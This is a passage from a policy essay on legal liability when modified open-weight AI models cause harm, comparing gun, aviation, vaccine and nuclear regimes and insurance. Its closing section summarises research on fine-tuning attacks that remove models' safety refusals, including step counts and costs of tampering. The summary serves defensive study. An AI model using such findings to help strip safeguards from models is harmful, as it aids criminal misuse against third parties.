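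Slater presents this as a template for fitting safety rules to open development. It suits the age law because Apple, Google and Microsoft can still check ages on most devices. Compensation is a harder problem. If legislators excuse the company from paying for the hospital outage, they can't shift the $1 billion bill to the firm, which doesn't have the money.

Legislators can also spare publishers by leaving liability out of a law. California's 2025 AI safety law lost its liability provisions. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the law's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

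### The gun makers' shield

The best-known American protection from liability for customers' crimes covers the gun industry. Starting in 1998, dozens of cities sued gun makers over the cost of shootings. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over harm from someone else's criminal misuse of a gun.

The act has exceptions. Victims can sue a seller who supplied a gun to someone the seller should have known was likely to misuse it. They can also sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation led to the harm. They can sue over a defective design unless a criminal fired the gun deliberately.

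Mexico tried to use the exception for lawbreaking, alleging that American manufacturers had aided illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers who armed Mexican drug cartels. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). It accepted that the manufacturers may have known that some dealers broke the law, but held that knowledge and indifference do not amount to aiding a crime. Mexico also complained that the companies had not made serial numbers harder to remove. The Court replied that federal law did not require this, and that failing to do it did not make the companies accomplices.

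A similar shield for AI would protect the company from the hospital's claim, because the customer committed a crime. It would not necessarily protect the company if the customer had aimed the product at its own network and the model had entered the hospital's instead. The gun shield is therefore narrower than a rule that spares publishers in every case.

Even without a shield, the decision makes it harder to accuse a publisher of aiding criminals merely because it knew that some of them would download its model and remove the safeguards. But the Court did not decide whether such a publisher would be negligent, and its reasoning does not prevent a legislature from imposing strict liability.

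The comparison with guns also has an important weakness. Federal law requires licensed dealers to check buyers' backgrounds and keep records of sales. Although these checks miss many criminals, they give Congress a reason to shield gun makers from liability. Anyone can download an open-weight model without going through a dealer, so a similar shield for AI would protect the developer without making anyone else responsible for screening users.

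### What happened to light aircraft

There is no direct evidence yet on whether liability would stop companies from publishing models. The best-documented parallel is the American light aircraft industry, whose output collapsed in the 1980s. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits, especially over old aircraft. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act (GARA), which generally bars claims against the maker of an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once 18 years have passed since its first delivery. The table shows approximate annual deliveries of American-made general aviation aircraft, based on figures from the manufacturers' trade association.

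| Year | Aircraft delivered | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 17,800 | Peak of production |
| 1983 | 2,700 | After a deep recession |
| 1986 | 1,500 | Cessna stops making piston-engined aircraft |
| 1994 | 900 | Congress passes GARA |
| 2000 | 2,800 | Cessna is making piston-engined aircraft again |
| 2007 | 3,300 | Peak of the recovery |
| 2010 | 1,300 | After the financial crisis |

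Those who blame liability can point to the industry's annual costs for claims and legal defence, which rose from about $24 million in the mid-1970s to more than $200 million in the mid-1980s. They can also cite Cessna, whose chairman promised to resume production if Congress limited claims over old aircraft. After GARA passed, the company built a new factory in Kansas and resumed production.

But deliveries had already fallen by 85 percent by 1983, during a recession with high interest rates and expensive fuel. The government had reduced support for veterans' flight training, and buyers could choose from a large stock of used aircraft built in the 1970s. The recovery also coincided with the boom of the late 1990s. If liability had been the main cause of the collapse, one would expect a fuller recovery once Congress limited it, but even in 2007 manufacturers delivered less than a fifth as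 many aircraft as in 1978.

The two explanations also overlap. Most claims came from aircraft already in service, so liability costs stayed high when sales fell. A total of $210 million comes to about $12,000 per aircraft when spread over 17,800 new aircraft, but $140,000 when spread over 1,500. The higher cost per aircraft probably drove prices up and sales down further. Liability seems to have turned a bad slump into a near-shutdown, and GARA probably helped to reverse part of the decline.

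Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) compared aircraft before and after they passed the age limit for the manufacturer's liability. The end of that liability was associated with a fall of about 14 percent in the probability of an accident. Owners retired old aircraft, flew less at night and took more precautions. This supports liability shields, but it may not apply to AI. Pilots who can no longer sue the manufacturer have a strong reason to be careful because they could be hurt in a crash, whereas the customer who attacked the hospital was not at risk from the attack.

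### Would publishers stop?

Liability would probably reduce open-weight publishing more sharply than it reduced aircraft production. Cessna could recover some of the cost by raising the price of its aircraft, but a company that gives away weights has no price to raise. It can easily host the model instead and charge for access, so hosting, which is easier to monitor, would replace some of the lost publishing. A hospital that cannot send its patient records to an outside server would still lose the valuable option of running the model on its own computers.

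The SAFE AI Act draft in Congress could discourage open-weight release if its liability for models' unintended actions extends to copies run on other people's computers. A developer could then owe damages for mistakes it could not observe or interrupt. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs also describes emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. A developer could obey an order to switch off a hosted model, but not an order to stop every copy of a published one. If the final text does not address this difference, cautious lawyers may advise developers not to publish capable models.

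A time limit on liability would soften the effect. The ARCH Act appears to set one of five years for published weights, if that is what its five-year clause means. That is much shorter than the 18 years GARA allows victims of light aircraft accidents, but longer relative to the product's useful life, because people fly light aircraft for decades, while better models usually replace a published one within a year or two.

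The two time limits also start at different points, GARA's when each aircraft is delivered and the ARCH Act's when the weights are released. Under GARA, the manufacturer of an aircraft sold in 1990 could be sued over it until 2008, even if the first of its type was sold in 1970. Under the ARCH Act, if the company published the weights in January 2027 and someone downloaded them in December 2031, the company would be liable for that new copy for about one more month.

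The ARCH Act might also benefit from borrowing GARA's exception for people outside the aircraft, who can sue even after the time limit. If a 30-year-old aircraft crashes into a house, the pilot's family generally cannot sue the manufacturer, but the people in the house can. This distinction makes sense because the pilot, unlike the people in the house, accepted some of the risk of an old aircraft. The hospital in the running case is in the same position as the people in the house, so a rule modelled closely on GARA would let it sue after the time limit too.

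### Developers in China

Liability works only on developers a court can reach. According to Axios, China currently dominates open-weight models, so an American rule might not reach the developers of many of the most important ones.

The hospital would first need to persuade an American court that it had jurisdiction over a Chinese developer. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a worker in New Jersey lost four fingers in a machine made by an English company. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue the company in New Jersey, because it had sold its machines through an independent distributor and had not targeted the state. A developer that only uploads weights to a public website might make the same argument. A developer that sells hosted access to American customers would have more trouble making it, at least if the claim were connected to those sales.

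The hospital would then have to collect the money. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments since 2017, but guidance from China's highest court lets them refuse the part of an award that greatly exceeds the actual loss. Chinese courts would probably refuse to enforce the very large punitive damages that Weil proposes.

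A dispute over Chinese drywall suggests that American courts still have some power over foreign companies that want to do business in the United States. Homeowners began suing in 2009 over drywall that gave off corrosive gases. One manufacturer, Taishan, at first ignored a judgment against it. In 2014 a federal judge held it in contempt and barred it from doing business in the country until it took part in the case. In 2019 it agreed to pay $248 million to settle. A developer with American cloud customers might settle too, but one that only gives away model files has little American business to lose.

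American publishers might therefore be the only ones to withdraw. If they did, the firm could build its product on a Chinese model, and the hospital would be no safer. The hospital might be worse off, because it would have no American publisher to sue. Under the AI LEAD Act, the firm could become liable in place of an unreachable developer, but it would still have only $5 million.

This is a serious objection to broad liability for publishers. It is strongest when the American model is behind open alternatives, and weaker when the model is better than all of them. If an American company is about to publish a model with hacking abilities that no Chinese open-weight model has, making the company hesitate could delay criminals' access to those abilities.

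American officials have other tools, including sanctions. Techdirt reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested sanctioning foreign developers that build models by distilling American ones. Sanctions might keep some Chinese models out of American businesses, but they would not remove the weights from criminals' computers or compensate the hospital.

### Misuse and unpaid victims

Criminals can run an open model on their own computers, where no host monitors them. According to the statement published by Anthropic, people may misuse powerful models for cyberattacks, and open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones because it is very difficult to monitor their use or apply safeguards to them. Attackers might also combine an open model with automated tools to attack many targets at little cost.

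Publishers can fairly argue that the marginal risk may still be small, because many methods of attack already exist and some attackers without an open model would presumably buy stolen access to a hosted one. But a familiar attack can add a lot of risk if it becomes cheap. If an attack costs a tenth as much and criminals attempt it ten times as often, a hospital with average defences faces ten times the danger.

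Victims need compensation whatever the marginal risk. Criminals are often unknown, abroad or poor, so exempting publishers would leave many victims with nobody to sue. In the running case, the hospital would recover $5 million from the firm and bear $995 million itself. Publishers could say that the hospital should have had better security, but that argument is weak against the stroke patient, who had no say in the hospital's security.

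Congress has sometimes protected suppliers from liability while still compensating victims. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several companies out of making childhood vaccines. A 1986 law moved most claims to a compensation fund, now financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. People with recognised injuries do not have to prove that the vaccine was defective, and the fund has paid out more than $5 billion. A similar fund for AI could protect publishers and still compensate victims, but open weights are free to download, so the money would have to come from elsewhere, such as a tax on the computing power people rent to run models. Legislators would then have to justify charging everyone who rents that computing power for harm done with published weights.

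## Who can prevent the harm and who can pay for it

A liability rule affects what people do before an accident as well as who pays afterwards. Economists therefore look for someone who can prevent the accident cheaply and has enough money to take the threat of damages seriously. In the running case, no single party fits that description, because the firm can take the better precaution but the company has the money.

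### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, an American law professor and later a judge, wanted courts to focus less on fault and make the "cheapest cost avoider" strictly liable. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he aimed to reduce the total cost of accidents. He included in that total the injuries, the precautions against them, the hardship when a large loss falls on one person, and the expense of the legal system.

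Under the test Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff set out in 1972, a court should find the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and "to act on that decision once it is made". The court does not have to decide, as it would under negligence, whether anyone should have prevented the accident.

A court in Venice reasoned this way in 2003, after a schoolgirl fell against the glass wall of a gym and was severely injured. It held the education authorities liable, partly because they could control the risk, pay for precautions and insure themselves. The case was easy because the same party could have installed stronger glass and could afford the damages.

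*Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) breaks Calabresi's idea into six factors, including who can reduce the risk most cheaply and who can best bear a loss. Liability is harder to assign when these are different parties, as they are when a small firm modifies a rich company's model.

### The running case in numbers

Suppose the firm's product has a 1 percent chance each year of causing the $1 billion hospital outage, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. The original developer can cut the risk by 40 percent for $1.5 million a year, though it is uncertain whether developers can achieve this with published weights. The firm can halve the risk for $1 million a year, for instance by checking that its clients own the networks they test. If both take care, the risk falls to 0.3 percent.

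The table gives the annual cost to everyone together, in millions of dollars.

| Who takes care | Chance of outage | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Company only | 0.6% | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Firm only | 0.5% | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Both | 0.3% | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

The best result requires care from both parties, but if only one could take care, it should be the firm. A court that looked only at the cost of precautions would therefore call the firm the cheapest cost avoider. But Calabresi's test also requires a party that will act on what it knows.

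### When the firm cannot pay

A firm with $5 million in assets is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for larger harms, so it probably won't act to prevent them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such parties take too little care and also engage in too many dangerous activities, because they ignore most of the harm when deciding whether to engage in them. Shavell's example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

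If neither party takes care, the firm has a 1 percent chance each year of losing its $5 million, an expected loss of $50,000. Spending $1 million to halve the risk would save the firm $25,000 in expected damages.

Suppose the company and the firm are both strictly liable, jointly and severally. The hospital collects $5 million from the firm and $995 million from the company. The company's precaution lowers the chance of an outage by 0.4 percentage points, which saves it about $3.98 million a year, so it spends the $1.5 million on the precaution. Under exclusive channeling, the company owes the whole $1 billion and the precaution saves it $4 million, so it makes the same choice. Under either rule, the firm takes no care and the total cost is $7.5 million.

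When the modifier has this little money, joint and several liability therefore prevents no more accidents than channeling does. The two rules differ only in who pays the firm's $5 million, an average of $30,000 a year, and in how many parties the hospital has to sue.

Proportionate liability does worse. If the company owes only a 10 percent share, its precaution saves it $400,000 a year, which is less than the precaution costs. Nobody then takes precautions, and the total cost rises to $10 million. Exempting the company from liability has the same effect.

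### Liability for what customers do

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, ask when manufacturers should pay for harm that their customers do to other people. Their examples include lawnmowers that throw stones and guns. In their model, manufacturers compete, customers can see how safe each product is, and both manufacturers and customers can take precautions.

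If customers can pay for all the harm they do, they alone should be liable. They will then use the product carefully, pay extra for worthwhile safety features, and buy the product only if it is worth more to them than its price plus the harm they expect to cause. Manufacturers don't need the threat of a lawsuit, because their customers already want a safer product.

If customers can't pay for all the harm they cause, Hay and Spier would have them pay what they can and make the manufacturer pay the rest. Customers would still be too careless, but manufacturers would have a reason to design safer products, and the price would reflect the harm customers can't pay for. In the running case, joint and several liability would divide the damages the same way. This is a good argument for holding the original developer liable when modifiers can't pay in full.

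The argument weakens when some customers are much more dangerous than others. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, a product costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine percent of customers do no harm and would pay up to $12.99 for it. The other 1 percent each do $300 of harm, cannot pay for any of it, and would pay up to $310.01 for the product. Average harm is $3 per customer, so a liable manufacturer has to charge $13, and the harmless customers stop buying. Only the dangerous customers are left, and the price rises to $310. Society would be better off if the manufacturer were not liable and everyone bought the product for $10.

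General-purpose models probably have a similar mix of users, most of them harmless. But the result holds only if the manufacturer can't tell its customers apart. A company that hosts its model can find out who its customers are and charge security firms more than schools. A company that gives away weights can't charge anyone more, so it can only withhold the model from everybody or accept the liability.

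Differences in customers' wealth cause another problem. A rich customer will have to pay for its own accidents, so it doesn't want to pay a price that also covers damages for poor customers' accidents. If manufacturers can't tell which customers are rich, they attract the rich ones with a product so safe and expensive that poor customers don't want it. In the case of AI, a bank might pay for a model with more restrictions than it needs.

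Hay and Spier leave legal costs out of their model. They accept that suing manufacturers is practical only if the shortfall justifies the expense. A shortfall of $995 million clearly does, but many accidents involving modified models will leave far smaller ones.

Channeling liability to the original developer also raises the question of where the chain of liability should end. The man who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 killed 168 people using fertilizer, diesel fuel and a rented truck. It is not obvious that the suppliers of all three should have paid. Shavell partly answers the question by arguing that extending liability to another party reduces risk to the extent that the party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. The original developer has the assets and had some control before it published the model. The manufacturer of its computer chips may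 be just as rich but has almost no influence over what the developer does with a model.

### When the modifier can pay

Some modifiers are large businesses. Suppose a software company worth $50 billion had built the security product. Exclusive channeling would free it from liability, so it would have no financial reason to spend $1 million on checking clients. The original developer would still take care, but the total cost would be $7.5 million a year, $2 million more than necessary.

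A negligence rule for the modifier avoids this waste. The company remains strictly liable to the hospital but can recover the whole loss from a modifier that failed to take a worthwhile precaution. A careless modifier faces expected damages of $6 million a year, so it spends the $1 million on its precaution. Since the modifier is careful, the company has nobody to recover from and bears any loss itself. The company therefore takes its own precaution too, which costs $1.5 million and saves it $2 million in expected losses by lowering the risk from 0.5 to 0.3 percent. The total cost is $5.5 million.

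Negligence also gives somewhat poorer modifiers a reason to take care. As Shavell explains, taking care under strict liability only makes it less likely that you will have to pay, whereas under negligence it frees you from liability completely. If the company takes care, the $1 million precaution is worthwhile under strict liability only for a modifier with at least $333 million at stake, while under negligence about $167 million is enough.

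The disadvantage is that a court has to determine what a careful modifier would have done, which is hard in an industry whose methods change every few months. Calabresi preferred strict liability partly because it avoids such questions.

Hay and Spier's first result suggests making a rich modifier solely and strictly liable. The modifier would take its own precaution and would pay the company up to $2 million a year for a safer model, which costs the company $1.5 million. This could work for a hosted model, since the modifier and the company already have a contract. It would probably fail for free weights, because thousands of businesses might benefit from a safer model and each would prefer that another paid for it.

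Splitting strict liability in fixed shares doesn't solve the problem either. If the modifier is careful, the company's precaution prevents $2 million of expected harm, so the company must bear at least 75 percent of the loss for the precaution to be worth the $1.5 million it would spend. If the company is careful, the modifier's precaution prevents $3 million, so the modifier must bear at least a third. For both to take care, their shares would have to add up to more than 108 percent. With an even split, only the modifier takes care, and the total is $6 million.

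Carbonara and colleagues, who study how to divide a loss between an injurer and a victim, note that sharing the loss need not weaken incentives to take care if only careful parties share it. The same reasoning applies to two injurers. If the company and the modifier split the loss equally when both were careful, but a careless party paid all of it, both would take care.

### How low a cap can go

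A cap on liability reduces what the company saves by taking care. The company's precaution costs $1.5 million and, if the firm is careless, lowers the chance of an outage by 0.4 percentage points. With a cap of $375 million, that reduces the company's expected liability by $1.5 million, which just covers the cost of the precaution. Under any lower cap, the company would do better to skip the precaution and risk paying the capped amount.

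If the modifier is careful, the company's precaution lowers the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, so the cap has to be higher, at least $750 million, to make the precaution worthwhile for the company. If a legislature set the cap at $500 million because it expected modifiers to be careless, and they turned out to be careful, the company would not take the precaution.

The company's own wealth has the same effect as a cap. A start-up worth $300 million that published the model would have too little to lose, even under unlimited liability. Trout is therefore right that a cap well above developers' wealth doesn't weaken their incentives if they must insure up to the cap and the insurer charges careless developers more.

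A cap also shifts losses to other people. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) observe in *Catastrophic Liability* that the cap on nuclear operators' liability does not limit the harm an accident can do. With a cap of $375 million and no public fund, the hospital would bear $625 million of its loss.

### Is the developer an operator or a supplier?

Channeling liability to the operator suits nuclear power because a reactor's operator controls the hazard, is easy to identify and has insurance. The original developer of an AI model may meet some of these conditions, depending mainly on whether it hosts the model or publishes the weights.

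A developer that hosts its model has fairly similar control to a plant operator, because it can monitor its users and cut them off. But an operator runs the whole plant, while the host runs only the model and usually knows little about the software and tools that customers connect to it.

Hay and Spier note that an employer can supervise workers and dismiss the bad ones, but a manufacturer usually can't control how people use its product after the sale. Hosting a model gives its developer some of an employer's powers.

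A host is also easy to identify. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) contrasts cloud services, which have known providers and contracts, with foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on), which many organisations in different countries may adapt in turn. Like a cloud service, a hosted model has a known provider and contracts, even if a customer has fine-tuned it.

Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operator's security was inadequate. They conclude that AI companies should also be responsible for misuse of their systems. This makes sense for a developer that hosts its model, but less for one that publishes it, because the developer can no longer secure the model after release.

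The publisher is more like the reactor supplier, which also loses control of its product on delivery. But victims lose little when the law protects a reactor supplier, because it delivers to a licensed plant whose operator must carry insurance and belongs to a scheme that provides billions more. The publisher releases its weights to anyone, including a firm with $5 million. If the law protected the publisher in the same way, nobody else would pay its $995 million.

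| | Reactor operator | Host of a model | Publisher of weights | Reactor supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the hazard in use | Yes | Controls the model, but not customers' software | No | No |
| Easy to identify | Yes | Usually | Only if the base model is known | Yes |
| Insured for third-party harm | Yes, by law | Not required; cover may be too small | Not required; cover may be too small | Yes, by the operator's cover in the US |
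| Someone else who can pay | Other operators, after an accident | Some customers | Some modifiers | The operator |

The analogy supports channeling reasonably well for hosted models. For published weights, it supports protecting the publisher only if the law also creates something like an operator, by requiring those who modify or deploy dangerous models to have licences and insurance. Without those requirements, the argument for making the publisher pay is mostly that it has money and had an earlier chance to reduce the risk.

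### Will insurers cover the losses?

American insurers have spent 2026 moving away from AI risk. Many older policies do not mention AI, so it is unclear whether they cover the harm it causes. Insurers call this "silent AI". In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing to exclude AI explicitly. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most policyholders had not checked their cover. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, an overview by the law firm Fenwick, describes the resulting cover as fragmented.

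It may be unclear what a new exclusion covers. If a policy excludes losses "arising out of" AI, an insurer might refuse the firm's claim because a model carried out the attack. The firm could reply that the loss arose from a customer's crime. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, wants more nuanced wording and warns that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

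A policy without an exclusion may not pay either. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports on a study that found the market split, with no clear standard, and warned that claims could be disputed when a policy doesn't mention AI. The firm therefore can't count on having much more than its own $5 million.

Some British insurers, by contrast, now state in their main commercial policies that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Tran describes new policies for financial losses caused by chatbots that invent facts. Insurers find such losses attractive to cover because the victim is easy to identify and the damage is easy to measure. We can infer little from these policies about whether anyone would insure a billion-dollar outage caused by a modified model.

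Developers also have trouble finding enough insurance. Before its planned IPO, Anthropic disclosed that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company warned that it might not have "sufficient coverage" and that perhaps no single insurer has the capacity to provide it (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

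Developers can also pay from their own money. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A leading developer could therefore probably survive the hospital's claim, but a smaller publisher might not. Insurance matters most for small publishers and for disasters much larger than this one.

The insurers' reluctance isn't only about size, since large airlines can buy more than $1 billion of liability cover. That cover is available partly because insurers have decades of data on crashes. They have no comparable record for AI, and one flawed base model could cause losses for many of their customers at once. For example, a new way of misusing a popular model could cause hundreds of attacks in a week, whereas plane crashes usually happen independently of each other.

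Demand for AI liability insurance may rise while the supply shrinks. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflicts over who pays because the Trump administration supports using liability to enforce AI safety. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four government measures to help build an American market for AI insurance.

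### Mutual insurance and a state backstop

AI companies could insure one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool research. Enforcement would be essential because sharing losses weakens each member's incentive to prevent them. If ten developers shared the hospital's loss equally, the company would pay only $100 million. Its precaution would then save the company $400,000 a year, much less than the precaution costs. But the ten developers together would save $4 million a year, so they would have good reason to make the company take the precaution.

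The government could also bear part of the largest losses. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, with a pricing model and public oversight. As a useful first step, Carpenter (2026) suggests in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the federal government make insurers estimate their losses from severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks.

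Those terrorism estimates concern a scheme that Congress created in 2002, after insurers began withdrawing cover. An insurer pays a deductible of 20 percent of its annual premiums for the relevant types of insurance, plus 20 percent of the losses above that. The government pays the rest, up to an overall limit, and charges nothing in advance.

Suppose a similar scheme covered AI, and the company's insurer collected $1 billion in relevant premiums. The insurer would pay $200 million of the hospital's claim plus a fifth of the remaining $800 million, or $360 million in total. The company's precaution would save the insurer $1.44 million a year, slightly less than the $1.5 million it costs, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it. The government could restore the incentive by charging for its share of the cover and charging careless developers more.

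Tran objects that a backstop would be unfair, because state support for vaccines helps to protect everyone's health, whereas private companies develop most AI for profit. A backstop for AI therefore risks "socializing losses while leaving profits privatized". Charging for the cover would answer much of this objection. The objection is also weaker for published weights, because most of their benefits go to people other than the publisher. However, a publisher with no revenue from its model would struggle to pay the charge.

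### Making modifiers answerable

A right of recourse does little by itself when the modifier is poor. For example, the original developer could recover at most $5 million from a modifier with $5 million in assets. Requiring modifiers to carry insurance could make recourse useful.

Suppose the company is strictly liable but can recover from a careless firm, and the law requires the firm to carry $200 million of insurance against such claims. If the company takes care, a fair premium for a careless firm is $1.2 million a year. A careful firm would owe nothing after an accident, so its premium would be close to zero. The firm therefore spends $1 million on care. The company also takes care, because it can't recover anything from a careful firm. The total cost is $5.5 million, the lowest available, even though the firm has only $5 million of its own.

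Insurance that paid whether or not the firm was at fault would bring back the problem with fixed shares. It would have to cover about $333 million to change the firm's behaviour, and the firm would then bear less than the 75 percent it needs to bear.

All this depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory cover tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe their care, and less careful if they can't. An insurer could probably check whether the firm asks clients for proof that they own a network. It would have more trouble judging whether fine-tuning had removed refusals that the firm should have kept. If the insurer charged every firm the same premium, the firm would have even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because it would no longer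 be risking its own $5 million.

The law could instead require modifiers to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell objects that this excludes businesses that could easily afford the expected harm but not the worst case. If both parties are careful, the expected harm from the firm's product is $3 million a year. If the product earns $10 million a year, it is worth having, but a rule requiring $1 billion in assets would ban it.

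Compulsory insurance can also drive a business out of the market, which is sometimes the right result. If a product earns less than the harm it is likely to cause, its owner should not be able to keep selling it just because victims can't collect damages. But if insurers refuse to cover AI at any price, compulsory insurance would in effect ban good products along with bad ones. A legislature would need to make sure cover was available before requiring it.

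Insurance for modifiers should not replace the company's liability either. Hay and Spier warn that compulsory insurance for users does not by itself lead manufacturers to make their products safer. Without that liability, the company would have little reason to spend $1.5 million a year to protect the firm's insurer.

Licence terms could achieve some of this without a new law. A company that hosts its model can ask the firm for proof of insurance before opening an account, and close the account if the policy lapses. It could also require the firm to reimburse it for any damages, although the ARCH Act would void that promise for liability under the Act. A requirement that the firm insure itself against victims' claims would probably remain valid, because it does not make the firm cover the company's losses.

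The company can write the same terms into a licence for published weights, but it won't know who has ignored them. A law requiring insurance could work better for businesses that sell modified models openly, as it does for car owners in many states. It would still be hard to enforce against people who modify a model privately and use it for crime. Some states have funds for people injured by uninsured drivers, and a similar fund could pay the victims of unknown or uninsured modifiers. If developers paid into it according to the risk their models added, they would keep some incentive to make those models safer.

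## Whether developers can make models resist modification

The running case assumes that the company can cut the risk of the hospital outage by 40 percent for $1.5 million a year. If it can, liability gives it a reason to spend the money. If no such precaution exists for published weights, liability can only change whether the company publishes them. The argument for developer liability therefore depends partly on tamper resistance, meaning how well a model's safeguards survive when other people alter its weights. Casper and colleagues write that it is not yet clear whether developers can make models tamper-resistant enough to create meaningful barriers to misuse.

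### Training a model against tampering

A model that refuses to help with a crime usually still has the ability to help. Fine-tuning trains the model on one batch of examples per step, and it takes few steps to remove ordinary refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that safeguards added after a model's main training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

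Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make safeguards last longer by simulating attacks during training. Their method, called TAR, fine-tunes a copy of the model on forbidden material and measures how much the copy recovers. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack recovers less. Over many rounds, it tries to make this sum as small as possible:

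(weight on resistance) × (average success of simulated attacks) + (weight on usefulness) × (loss of ordinary ability)

The second term matters because a developer could easily make a model tamper-resistant by filling it with random numbers, but the model would be useless.

The researchers applied TAR to a model with 8 billion weights and tested it on multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, where guessing scores 25 percent. The unprotected model scored 70.5 percent. After 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the protected model averaged 35.2 percent, while with rival methods the score rose back above 61 percent. However, TAR reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across versions for biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. It did much less to protect refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded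 64 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a model with ordinary refusal training.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then reran three attacks that TAR had reportedly at least partly survived, repeating each five times with a little randomness. The best run of every attack brought the score back above 60 percent, close to that of the unprotected model. Training the model on harmless biology also largely restored the score, so the model had probably kept the forbidden knowledge all along. An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, but the later version claims hundreds.

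An average over 26 attacks is a poor measure of security, because a criminal needs only one attack to work and can keep trying. Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, like the ratings for safes. One rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

This kind of safeguard has also done poorly in newer tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, with many settings for each. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general test. Every model reached at least 0.74. Most of the models were small, with 8 billion weights or fewer, but early tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave scores of 0.86 and 0.93.

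Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood malicious attacks. TAR reduced the average harm score after these attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not help on the other two. Some defences did better when the researchers tuned them against a much weaker attack, in the best case reducing the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might stop a business from removing safeguards by accident, but it would not stop a determined criminal.

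### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats. In one version, a small AI classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training text. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of documents.

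The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had withstood, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. The share should be even smaller for a larger model, because the computing power needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model.

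Even if a model resists 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, running more is cheap. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 at the $3 an hour per chip assumed earlier. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200. By the earlier formula, training the company's much larger model on 300 million tokens would cost about $400.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is not much of an obstacle and argue that data may be a bigger one. The dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous dataset might require rarer expertise. The argument is reasonable for biology, though it may weaken as models get better at writing training data.

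Filtering may also work better if the developer suppresses what the filter misses. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text but regularly interrupted the training to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. A model with about 1 billion weights needed 0.1 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression, about 20 times as many. For their smallest model, suppression raised the number only threefold.

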